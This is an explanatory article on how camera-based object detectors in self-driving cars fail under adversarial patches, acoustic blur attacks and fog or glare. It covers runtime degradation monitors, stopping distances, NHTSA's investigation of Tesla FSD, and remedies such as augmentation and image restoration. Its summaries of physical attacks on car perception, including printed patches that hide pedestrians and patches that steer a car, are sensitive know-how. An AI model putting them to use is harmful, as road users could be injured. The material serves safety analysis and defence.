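| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 26.0% | 47.5% |

Random patterns hid someone in about a fifth of the images, perhaps because any patch covers part of the body. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA hid barely more people than a random pattern did, although mAP was 53.4 with T-SEA and 82.5 with the random pattern. Some of the mAP lost in fog and blur may likewise come from inaccurate bounding boxes that would still make a car brake.

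Cao and colleagues also printed the patch on a sheet of A4 paper. A person wore it on their chest while a phone filmed them from inside a car approaching at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector from 2020, missed the person for 2.3 consecutive seconds, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 seconds for patches from three earlier methods. When the person held blank paper, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9, so the paper alone did not cause the misses.

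At 7 km/h, a car covers about 4.5 m in 2.3 seconds, and the gap began when the person was roughly 4 m away. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier examples, the car would need only about 1 m to stop. A complete driving system could have stopped the car before the gap began if it had detected the person reliably from farther away. The experiment is good evidence that a printed patch can cause a long gap, but it used one person standing still and no braking system, so it is weak evidence that the patch would cause a collision.

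### Attacks that need no print

Haque and colleagues' second step is too strict, because attackers have other ways to reach a vision system. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, includes attacks on the training data, which take effect before the camera records anything. Other attacks use a projector to insert a pattern into the camera's image. An attacker can also imitate a natural corruption or cause a real one.

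Ozdag, Raj and colleagues, in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations* (2019), added depth-based fog to street photographs and tested the Inception classifier on them. They varied the fog and kept the mildest version that changed the classifier's label. Inception labelled a minivan "fountain" and bicycles "submarine" or "scuba diver". They list 62 such photographs but do not say how many they tried, so the results give no failure rate. An object detector might respond differently.

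In *fakeWeather* (2022), Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues added patterns to photographs to imitate rain, snow or hail on a lens. They needed to know only the image size, and used the same mask for every photograph in a test. The masks fooled three networks in 30% to 82.5% of attempts on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so a one-pixel "drop" covers the same share of the picture as a square about 30 pixels wide in a 1,000-pixel image. The masks were based on observed weather patterns, not optimised against a network, so the experiment is closer to a corruption benchmark than to an ordinary adversarial attack.

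*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) uses a generative network to create foggy images that change the steering angles computed by other networks. It proposes these images as a test for steering networks.

All three studies changed image files. To use such images against a moving car, an attacker would have to break into the link between its camera and its computer, which is harder than putting up a sticker.

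Poltergeist, an attack published in 2021, creates the corruption inside the camera. Many cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture. Sound can disturb these sensors, so the camera corrects for a movement that never happened and blurs the image. In experiments, detectors then missed objects, reported objects that were not there, or gave them the wrong class. The attacker has to get sound to the sensors while the camera is recording, but needs no printed patch and no access to the image file.

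Such attacks weaken the claim that a live camera keeps attackers out. They also give engineers another reason to test for blur, because a detector that handles blur from potholes may also handle blur from sound better.

### When a patch meets noise

Patches and natural corruptions can occur in the same image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) combined existing patches with three kinds of simulated noise at severity level 2 and tested ten classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the accuracy of four of the classifiers.

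| Classifier | Clean | Patch only | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 67.0% | 66.1% |

The transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny lost far less accuracy than the two CNNs. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that noise makes patches more effective. The accuracy figures can't establish this, because the comparison has no column for noise without a patch. Noise alone might account for much of the additional loss.

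Their separate measure of attack success is better evidence. For ResNet-50, it rose from 7.0% with the patch alone to 27.7% with added Gaussian noise. The measure evidently does not count every error, since ResNet-50 got 39% of the images wrong with the patch alone. It probably counts only images that received the label the attacker wanted. Random errors would rarely produce that label, so the rise suggests that noise makes the patch more effective.

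The result may not apply to fog or blur. Both would weaken the patch's pattern as well as the object beneath it, and the experiment included neither. Noise is a practical concern, though, because an attacker could wait until dusk, when the camera raises its gain.

### Threat models and triggering conditions

Security engineers and safety engineers describe these dangers differently. A security engineer starts with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, what they know about the system, and which parts of it they can reach. The table compares four of the studies on these three points.

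| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, commercial cars | Hide a road sign | Public detectors only | Surface of the sign |
| Wang and colleagues, simulation | Hide a sign or pedestrian | The detector under attack | Sign or clothing |
| Cao and colleagues | Hide a pedestrian | One public detector and low-resolution photographs | Paper on a person's chest |
| Marchisio and colleagues | Cause any wrong label | Size of the image | The image file |

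A high success rate for an adversarial patch means little unless the threat model is known, because an attacker who knows the detector can make a much more effective patch than one who has only a similar public model.

For natural corruptions, the corresponding concept is the triggering condition in ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. The standard covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a working camera faces a low sun. Deliberate attacks fall under security standards. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that makes the system react in a way that leads to hazardous behaviour. Engineers look for these conditions in the places where the car will drive, estimate how often they occur, and test how the system responds.

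A detector's success in fog is better evidence of how it will perform next year than its success against a printed patch, because an attacker can redesign the patch. If a manufacturer halves the number of signs its cars miss in fog, the improvement lasts as long as the roads, weather and software stay similar. In the 2023 simulation, patches that had caused no missed stops often caused them after a redesign.

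A faded sign or an ordinary sticker on a sign is a possible triggering condition, but a sticker printed with a patch optimised against a detector is an attack. In *Off the Rails*, a patch with a random texture left collision rates unchanged, which suggests that ordinary stickers rarely have the effect of an optimised patch. But random patterns hid pedestrians in Cao and colleagues' images, so engineers still need to test for such patterns.

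### Comparing the two risks

Both hazards fit on one scale if risk is calculated as

risk = frequency × chance of failure × harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that cars pass stop signs 1,000,000 times. Fog is present on 2% of these passes and causes one extra missed sign per hundred foggy passes. On another 20 passes, the sign carries a patch that causes a miss half the time.

| | Fog | Patches |
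|---|---|---|
| Affected passes | 20,000 | 20 |
| Chance of an extra miss | 1% | 50% |
| Extra missed signs | 200 | 10 |

If every missed sign does the same harm, fog is 20 times as great a threat as patches, even though a patch is 50 times more likely to cause a miss on any one pass. This is the most plausible reading of Haque and colleagues' claim. If patches succeeded 6.67% of the time, as they did on the commercial cars, instead of 50%, they would cause only about 1.3 misses.

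Whether fog causes more misses than patches depends just as much on fog's own failure rate. If sign memory reduced fog's extra misses to one in 2,000 passes, fog would also cause only 10. The large mAP losses measured in simulated fog do not establish this rate, because they come from single images and cover many kinds of object at many distances. *Safety2Drive* (2025) includes 20 corruptions and adversarial attacks in one driving benchmark. Researchers can use such a benchmark to compare the chances of failure under the same conditions, but they have to measure how often each corruption or attack occurs on the road.

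Repeated exposure to a patch can reverse the ranking. At a 50% success rate, a patched sign causes 200 misses in 400 passes, which takes four days if 100 vulnerable cars drive past it each day. The commercial test suggests that cars of the same model with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, since the two successful patches worked on every run. But if only one model in four is vulnerable, as in that test, more cars must pass the sign to produce the same number of misses.

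An attacker can also choose where to put the patches. Suppose that at an average junction, one in 1,000 missed stop signs leads to a crash. The 200 misses in fog would then cause 0.2 crashes on average. If the attacker picks a blind junction with fast cross traffic, where one miss in 20 leads to a crash, the 10 misses from patches would cause 0.5. Patches would then be the larger threat despite causing far fewer misses.

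Targeting changes the kind of harm as well as the amount. Fog can make a car miss a turn, but it cannot lead a chosen car to a place an attacker has picked. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested different patches on a phone screen in front of a physical test platform. One patch turned the steering left by 20.5 degrees on average, another turned it right by 13.1 degrees, and a third returned it almost to straight ahead. The patches worked despite camera noise and changes in lighting.

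Fog affects every car in a region on the same morning, so the missed detections it causes are clustered in time and place. Drivers and automated systems may slow down, which reduces the harm of each missed detection, but crossing traffic is also harder to see. A manufacturer can estimate the net effect from weather records, test drives and crash reports. Past counts of signs with adversarial patches are a poor guide to their future frequency, because one person with a printer can change the number overnight.

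## Detecting degraded vision in time to act

A detector that misses pedestrians in fog is less dangerous if the car has already slowed down. To slow down in time, the car needs degradation detection, which checks during the drive whether the camera image is too poor to rely on. It works in four steps.

1. The software estimates the quality of the current image. It has no clean picture of the same scene for comparison, so it cannot use measures such as PSNR or SSIM.
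2. It decides whether the detector is still reliable enough for the car's speed.
3. If not, it warns the driver, slows the car, or does both.
4. If the image stays poor, it hands control to the driver or stops the car.

An estimate of image quality is not enough to tell whether a detector is reliable, because the same degradation affects detectors differently. In the RoboBEV tests, DETR3D kept 93% of its score under simulated fog, while BEVerse kept only 60% under the same fog. The detection range a car needs also depends on its speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second stops within 10 m from 30 km/h, so a detection range of 50 m is more than enough. From 90 km/h, the same car needs about 65 m to stop, so 50 m is too short.

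If the image stays poor, what happens next depends on who is responsible for driving. In a driver-assistance system, a person supervises the whole time and must be ready to take over. A robotaxi has no driver, so it must slow down or stop by itself. If it stops in its lane in fog, traffic behind may hit it.

False alarms are also a problem. Each one brakes the car or calls on the driver unnecessarily, and a driver who gets many may start to ignore every alarm.

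### Why confidence scores are a poor alarm

A detector already produces confidence scores, but only for the objects it reports. A fall in these scores is therefore an incomplete warning that the image is getting worse, because objects the detector misses have no score.

The pedestrian in the earlier example scores 0.81 in clear air and 0.43 in fog. If a lorry beside her scores 0.92 and 0.88, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports both in clear air, with an average confidence of 0.87. In fog, it reports only the lorry, and the average rises to 0.88. A monitor tracking the average would register a slight improvement when the detector lost the pedestrian. If the fog hid the lorry too, the detector would return an empty list, as it does on an empty road.

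*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, by the Fraunhofer group behind COCO-Degradation, measured how well various signals separate clean COCO photographs from corrupted ones. It used AUROC, the chance that a signal rates a randomly chosen corrupted image as more degraded than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing. The best confidence signal scored 52.9% at the mildest severity and 77.7% at the strongest, so it hardly reacts until the damage is severe.

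Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty in each box's position. This signal did worse, reaching at most 66.5% at the strongest level, and it has the same weakness of needing a box.

Another approach is to flag images that look unlike the training images. Such a program may flag a carnival procession in clear weather but miss haze on a familiar street. The researchers tested six versions of one such method, normalising flows, which estimates how probable an image's internal features are. At the two mildest severity levels, all six scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

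### Degradation manifolds

The Fraunhofer group's own monitor sorts images by their damage instead of their content. It adds a small network to an existing detector.

1. The small network reads feature maps from several stages of the detector. Fine noise shows up in the early stages, while severe damage also reaches the later ones.
2. It condenses them into a short list of numbers, which places the image at a point on a sphere. The "manifold" in the name is the arrangement of these points.
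3. In training, a program applies the same random chain of damage, such as blur followed by compression, to two different photographs. It adjusts the small network to bring their points together and to push photographs with different damage apart. The paired photographs have only the damage in common, so the network has to learn to recognise that.
4. The program averages the points of clean training photographs to get a reference point.
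5. On the road, the monitor calculates how far each new image lies from this reference.

The degradation score is

*S* = 1 − **z**·**μ**

where **z** is the direction of the new image's point from the centre of the sphere and **μ** is the direction of the reference. The product is the cosine of the angle between them. An image 20 degrees from the reference scores 0.06, and one 60 degrees away scores 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, which engineers set by deciding how many false alarms they will accept on clean images.

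Training the small network requires neither labels for the type of damage nor examples of the detector failing. In the main experiments, it ran beside the detector and left the detector's output unchanged. The researchers kept the two separate because a monitor has to be sensitive to the same damage that should not affect a good detector.

The table compares the monitor with four alternatives on COCO photographs with mixed corruptions. Activation histograms, another 2026 method from the same group, are based on the detector's internal values. ARNIQA is a network trained to judge image quality, and the researchers measured how far its internal values moved from those for clean images.

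| Monitor (AUROC) | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold on YOLOv10-m | 88.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| ARNIQA | 73.6% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| Activation histograms | 64.4% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Best confidence signal | 52.9% | 61.5% | 77.7% |
| Best normalising flow at level 1 | 49.9% | 58.8% | 69.1% |

The large lead at level 1 is the most useful result, because a car needs the warning while the image is still only slightly degraded. Some of the lead probably comes from training on blur, noise and compression, which also appear in the test, although the researchers created the training and test versions with different programs. Without retraining, the monitor also scored between 94% and almost 100% on images from other cameras, taken from the traffic collections KITTI and DETRAC, with the same kinds of simulated damage.

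Real weather was harder for the monitor. The researchers tested it on bad-weather images from three driving datasets, with and without simulated weather in its training. On BDD, a dataset of dashcam images, adding simulated weather to the training raised the AUROC from 65.0% to 88.5%. The table shows the results for the other two, Seeing Through Fog and DSERT-RoLL.

| Real weather (AUROC) | Seeing Through Fog, without | Seeing Through Fog, with | DSERT-RoLL, without | DSERT-RoLL, with |
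|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 77.4% | 81.5% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| Heavy rain | 78.8% | 86.7% | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| Heavy snow | 68.9% | 71.9% | 85.3% | 95.3% |

Simulated weather helped in every case, but the same monitor did far better on foggy images from one collection than on those from the other. The researchers kept only images with strong visible weather effects, so these results do not show whether the monitor would react to thin fog at the edge of a fog bank.

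A monitor with an AUROC of 81.5% could still miss most foggy frames in a car. If the scores of clear and foggy images follow two bell curves of equal width, and engineers accept a false alarm on 1% of clear frames, the monitor would catch only about 15% of foggy frames. With an AUROC of 97.3%, it would catch about 66%.

At 30 frames per second, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. A practical system would have to combine frames, for example by raising the alarm only if most of the last 15 exceed the threshold. This takes up to half a second and removes isolated errors, but not persistent ones, such as a pale wall that looks like fog in every frame. The published monitor judges each frame separately, and its designers leave the use of video to later work.

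They also point out that the score measures how far an image is from clean conditions, not whether the detector is failing. A detector may work on a damaged image and miss an object in a clean one. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure how many objects its detector misses at each score, separately for fog, blur and glare, and may have to reset the threshold whenever it changes the camera.

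### How much warning a car needs

An accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late. The distance a car needs to stop is

*D* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

- *v* is the car's speed.
- *t* is the time from detecting an obstacle until the brakes take effect.
- *a* is the deceleration.

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car travels 12.5 m before it brakes and 52 m while braking, or about 65 m in total.

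Now suppose that fog prevents the detector from finding a stationary car until it is 50 m away. For the hypothetical detector that needs half of an object's normal contrast, this happens at a visibility of about 216 m. After the reaction time, 37.5 m remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at

√(25² − 2 × 6 × 37.5) = √175 ≈ 13 m/s

or about 48 km/h.

This calculation assumes that the car brakes by itself. If it hands control to the driver instead, every second the driver takes adds 25 m. The table shows the effect of three takeover times, which are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any system.

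| Time until braking | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Impact speed with a warning 50 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, automatic | 12.5 m | 65 m | 13 m/s |
| 1 s, driver | 25 m | 77 m | 18 m/s |
| 2 s, driver | 50 m | 102 m | 25 m/s |
| 3 s, driver | 75 m | 127 m | 25 m/s |

If a warning comes 50 m before the obstacle, a driver who needs two seconds to react reaches the obstacle just as the brakes take effect, so the warning does not reduce the impact speed.

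The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm when it detects fog, before any obstacle comes within range. If it does so 200 m before the stationary car, a driver who takes over in three seconds still has 125 m left, more than twice the braking distance. The driver has to use this distance to slow down, even though the road ahead may look empty.

With a detection range of 50 m and automatic braking, a car can stop in time from about 78 km/h. Slowing to that speed from 90 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds and 39 m. If the car relies on a driver who needs two seconds to start braking, the safe speed is only 55 km/h, and slowing to that speed at the same rate takes almost 100 m.

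### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A US investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, centres on late warnings. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its system and released a software update that added a degradation detection system.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened the investigation on 17 October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Another involved a reported injury. The notice covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

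On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then, the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, and the toll was still one death and one reported injury. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

NHTSA had also become more specific about the suspected fault. In 2024, it was asking whether the system reacted appropriately to poor visibility. Its notice for the new stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

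Within the four steps, some of these failures involve the estimate of image quality, and others involve the time left to respond. At 25 m/s, a car alerted one second before impact has 25 m left, less than half the distance it needs for braking alone.

Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, according to NHTSA, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. It later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

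Even Tesla's own estimate suggests that the update would have helped little. An earlier alert could "affect" a crash without preventing it, and the estimate suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated system.

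### What nine crashes can tell

An engineering analysis examines whether a defect exists, and NHTSA has not established that FSD has one. The crash summaries leave out the video, speeds and detection distances that an outsider would need to judge each case, including whether glare at the scene caused the crash.

We also can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far its cars have driven with FSD in poor visibility. Nine crashes would be alarming over a million kilometres of fog and glare but very few over a billion. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports 1.74 million active FSD customers in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how often they use the system in fog.

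The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Even if the count is complete, chance makes it imprecise, since nine crashes would not be surprising if the true average over the same distance were anywhere from about 4 to 17.

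People crash in fog and low sun too, so to find out whether FSD increases the danger, investigators would also need the crash rate of people driving similar cars without it in the same conditions.

If NHTSA's account of the crashes is right, cars in ordinary use have crashed after poor visibility, and the alarm meant to protect their drivers came too late or not at all. The simulated tests of fog and glare could not establish this narrower point.

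### Tesla's position

Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. In a letter to NHTSA, it describes FSD (Supervised) as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise at all times. On this view, a driver who sees fog or glare should take over without waiting for an alert.

The company also said during an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to NHTSA's summary of the first stage of the investigation. If the term means that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, the method could preserve contrast that processing would discard. But it could not recover detail from pixels that had reached their maximum value, or remove stray light that the lens had spread over the sensor. The claim as NHTSA reports it concerns glare, so fog and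 dust would remain problems even if it is correct.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defending the company's reliance on cameras more generally. He argues that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution. The comparison has little bearing on detecting degraded vision, because a driver blinded by the sun usually knows it, whereas a detector can return an empty list without any sign of trouble.

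Tesla's public statements fit poorly with its position that the driver must be ready to step in. The company posted that FSD Supervised could drive in whiteout conditions. When another post said that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it could operate "in all conditions". In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla whether these and other statements were accurate. The agency had already asked the company in May 2024 to make its messages consistent with its user instructions, as Krisher reported in *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*.

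A driver who trusts such statements is likely to respond more slowly to a warning. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were limiting FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

Tesla uses a cabin camera to check whether the driver is paying attention, but this camera may fail in the same conditions as the road cameras. According to the owner's manual, the monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes (Digital Trends, 2026). Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when glare is most likely to disturb the road cameras.

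### The figures that NHTSA requested

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests. Several are for the exact quantities in the stopping-distance calculation.

| Figure requested | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time from when fog or another obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | At 25 m/s, the car covers 25 m in each second of delay |
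| Time from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages | Shows how long the driver has to take over |
| Greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Sets the speed from which the car can still stop |
| Time between the last visibility alert and each crash | Shows whether the driver could have avoided it |
| Correct, missed and false alarms of two versions of the visibility check | Shows what Tesla gave up to reduce false alarms |
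| Distance driven each month in each driving mode | Allows a crash rate for FSD as a whole |

The mileage request does not include a breakdown by visibility, so even a full answer would give only an overall rate for driving with FSD, not a separate rate for fog or glare.

NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable. A 2024 update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In an earlier inquiry into Autopilot, Tesla had described a stronger response, saying that when poor camera visibility switched off adaptive cruise control, the car displayed a message, sounded a single chime and slowed down. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver looking out of the side window will probably notice it later. In its letter, NHTSA asks for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

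Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and to Tesla's changes to its degradation detection. The document is not public, so its title alone is not proof that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was a mistake.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight requests, including those on photon counting, the "Radar Saves Us" document and the details of each crash. Tesla still had to provide the warning times and detection distances by 12 August.

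By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. On 4 December it rejected a petition to recall Teslas over unintended acceleration, which is a separate matter.

No public version of Tesla's answers to the July letter had appeared by then either. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep earlier answers confidential, arguing that they would help competitors. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. Without the warning times and the detection distances in fog, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can calculate how fast a car using FSD could travel and still stop in time.

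## Training, image restoration and extra sensors as remedies

An early warning lets a car slow down in fog, but the car could slow down less if its detector still found pedestrians. Engineers can train the detector's network on damaged images, clean up each image before recognition, adjust the network while it runs, or add sensors less affected by fog and glare.

### Training on altered images

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training photographs. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls it a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Augmentation makes training longer but does not slow the network on the road, because the finished network is no larger.

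Training on a single kind of image damage gives narrow protection. Kotyan and Vargas summarise experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did not cope with other types. AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), the training method that appeared in the MUFIA tests, therefore uses random mixtures of image changes.

1. For each training photograph, the program draws three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
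2. It applies each chain to a separate copy and blends the three copies with random weights.
3. It blends the mixture with the original photograph so that the object stays recognisable.
4. It makes a second mixture in the same way and trains the network to give similar answers for all three images.

Training lowers the sum

*L*(*p*₁, *y*) + *λ*·JS(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃)

- *L* is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original photograph, whose correct label is *y*.
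- *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the two mixtures.
- JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions lie from their average. It is 0 if they agree.
- *λ* sets how much agreement counts.

If a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original image and 0.6 and 0.3 for the two mixtures, the divergence is 0.14.

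Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on altered images but excluded every alteration that overlapped with the test corruptions, including blur, noise and changes of brightness or contrast. The average error of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs still fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. The gain on larger photographs was smaller, about ten percentage points for ResNet-50 in the MUFIA study.

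A network trained without blur can still become familiar with it through other image alterations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on blends of altered copies of images and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot, while colour changes did not help at all. A motion-blurred picture is an average of shifted sharp ones, so a blend of shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

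To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues apply an alteration to 100 photographs and record the average change in the values of a network's last hidden layer. The distance between a training method and a corruption is

*d* = min ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*c*)‖

where *f*(*a*) is the change from one training alteration, *f*(*c*) is the average change from the corruption, and the minimum covers 100,000 randomly drawn alterations. They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, a smaller distance went with fewer errors (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much between photographs.

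The formula uses the closest alteration because a few similar examples can be enough to keep errors low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur in one test, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. On new corruptions chosen to be unlike the standard ones, the training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse, although some still beat ordinary training. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore be partly due to training alterations that resemble the benchmark's corruptions.

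### Training a detector on fog

Benchmark rules forbid training on the test corruptions, but a car manufacturer knows its cars will meet fog and can train for it. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) measured the benefit in a driving simulator that showed the same scenes in clear air and in three thicknesses of fog. They trained one copy of the detector YOLOv8-m on clear images and a separate copy on each thickness of fog. The copy trained on clear images had an mAP of 69.2 in clear air, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

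| Training images | Visibility 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Fog of the same thickness | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

In the thickest fog, training on fog raised recall from 25% to 59%. At 100 m visibility, the fog-trained model exceeded the clear-air score. Panwar and colleagues suggest that this fog faded the background but left every labelled vehicle visible, since they labelled none beyond 100 m.

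These conditions are close to ideal, because the same program made the training and test fog, and each copy was tested only on the thickness it had trained on. The scenes also contain no labelled pedestrians or cyclists. The gain would probably be smaller in real fog, as Michaelis and colleagues' repainted images helped less in real snow and at night than in simulated fog.

One network can learn to handle several fog densities at once. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* replaced 30%, 50%, 70% or all of a drone detector's training images with foggy versions at five densities. Most of the improvement came from including any foggy images, and the share mattered less. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that even a few similar examples help a lot.

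Training on one kind of image damage can also make a network worse at handling another. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on noise lowered accuracy in fog. Engineers therefore have to test on kinds of damage that the training did not include. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) describes a detector for workshop tools whose developers added darkened, brightened, blurred and noisy pictures to both the training and the validation images. Their validation score measures how well the detector handles those four changes, but gives little indication of how well it would handle steam.

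### Restoring the image with CorrGAN

Restoration leaves the detector alone and repairs the picture. For fog, the simplest way is to solve the fog equation for the clear image:

*J* = (*I* − *A*·(1 − *t*)) / *t*

In the earlier example with a visibility of 150 m, the coat and the road differ by 14 levels at a distance of 100 m. Dividing by the transmission of 0.135 restores the original difference of 102 levels, but it also multiplies the noise by 7.4, so random variation of 3 levels becomes 22. The contrast is about 4.6 times the noise both before and after restoration. Restoration therefore returns the pixel values to the range the detector was trained on, but it doesn't recover any detail lost in the noise.

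Haque and colleagues, who developed the CorrGAN method, argue that detecting a corrupted image is not enough because a self-driving car still needs a correct answer to act.

1. A separate monitor rejects an image that looks unlike the training images.
2. A network called the noise classifier decides which corruption the image contains.
3. A generator trained for that one corruption calculates a correction for every pixel and adds it to the image.
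4. The recognition network classifies the repaired image.

The generators come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. If *x* is the corrupted image, *x*₀ the clean original and *x*′ the repaired version, training lowers

*L*(GAN) + ‖*x*′ − *x*₀‖ + ‖Hid(*x*′) − Hid(*x*₀)‖

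The first term rewards realistic images, and the second rewards pixels close to the original. Hid stands for the outputs of four groups of layers inside the recognition network, so the third term rewards repaired images that produce outputs close to the original's in those layers. Haque and colleagues added it because adversarial examples show that a tiny difference in pixels can change the network's answer.

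In tests on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by fog or brightness changes, CorrGAN corrected up to 75.2% of the images that the network had misclassified. This was over ten percentage points more than Defense-GAN, an older method that compares only pixels. The noise classifier distinguished fog from brightness changes with 97.47% accuracy.

The experiment assumes that the misclassified images have already been identified. A real system lacks this information, so it would also repair images it had classified correctly, and might then misclassify some of them. If a network misclassifies 2,000 of 10,000 foggy images, correcting 75.2% of them adds 1,504 right answers. If the repair causes errors on 5% of the other 8,000, the system loses 400 right answers, leaving a net gain of 1,104.

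The noise classifier also distinguished between only two corruptions, and each additional one would need its own generator. The test images were 32 pixels wide and did not come from roads or factories, so the 75.2% does not show how many pedestrians or workers a camera would detect again after restoration.

### Whether a clearer picture means better recognition

Panwar and colleagues also used their simulator to test two methods of removing fog from images, or dehazing. The dark channel prior, from 2009, needs no training. It assumes that almost every small region of a clear outdoor photograph contains something dark, so if the darkest pixel in a region is bright, fog must have brightened it. DehazeFormer is a transformer trained on pairs of hazy and clear images, and one version received extra training on the simulator's fog. The table shows the results at 100 m visibility for the detector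 trained on clear images.

| Image given to the detector | PSNR (dB) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy, unrestored | 12.9 | 45.9 |
| Dark channel prior | 12.9 | 55.7 |
| DehazeFormer | 14.3 | 50.1 |
| DehazeFormer with extra training | 25.5 | 55.9 |

The extra training brought the restored pictures far closer to the clear originals, but the detector did no better on them than on pictures restored with the dark channel prior, a crude method from 2009. That method exaggerates contrast, which makes a picture less faithful but its edges easier to detect. The result supports Haque and colleagues' choice to compare hidden layers as well as pixels, though Panwar and colleagues did not test that kind of training. With every dehazer, the detector scored well below the 71.6 of the detector trained on fog.

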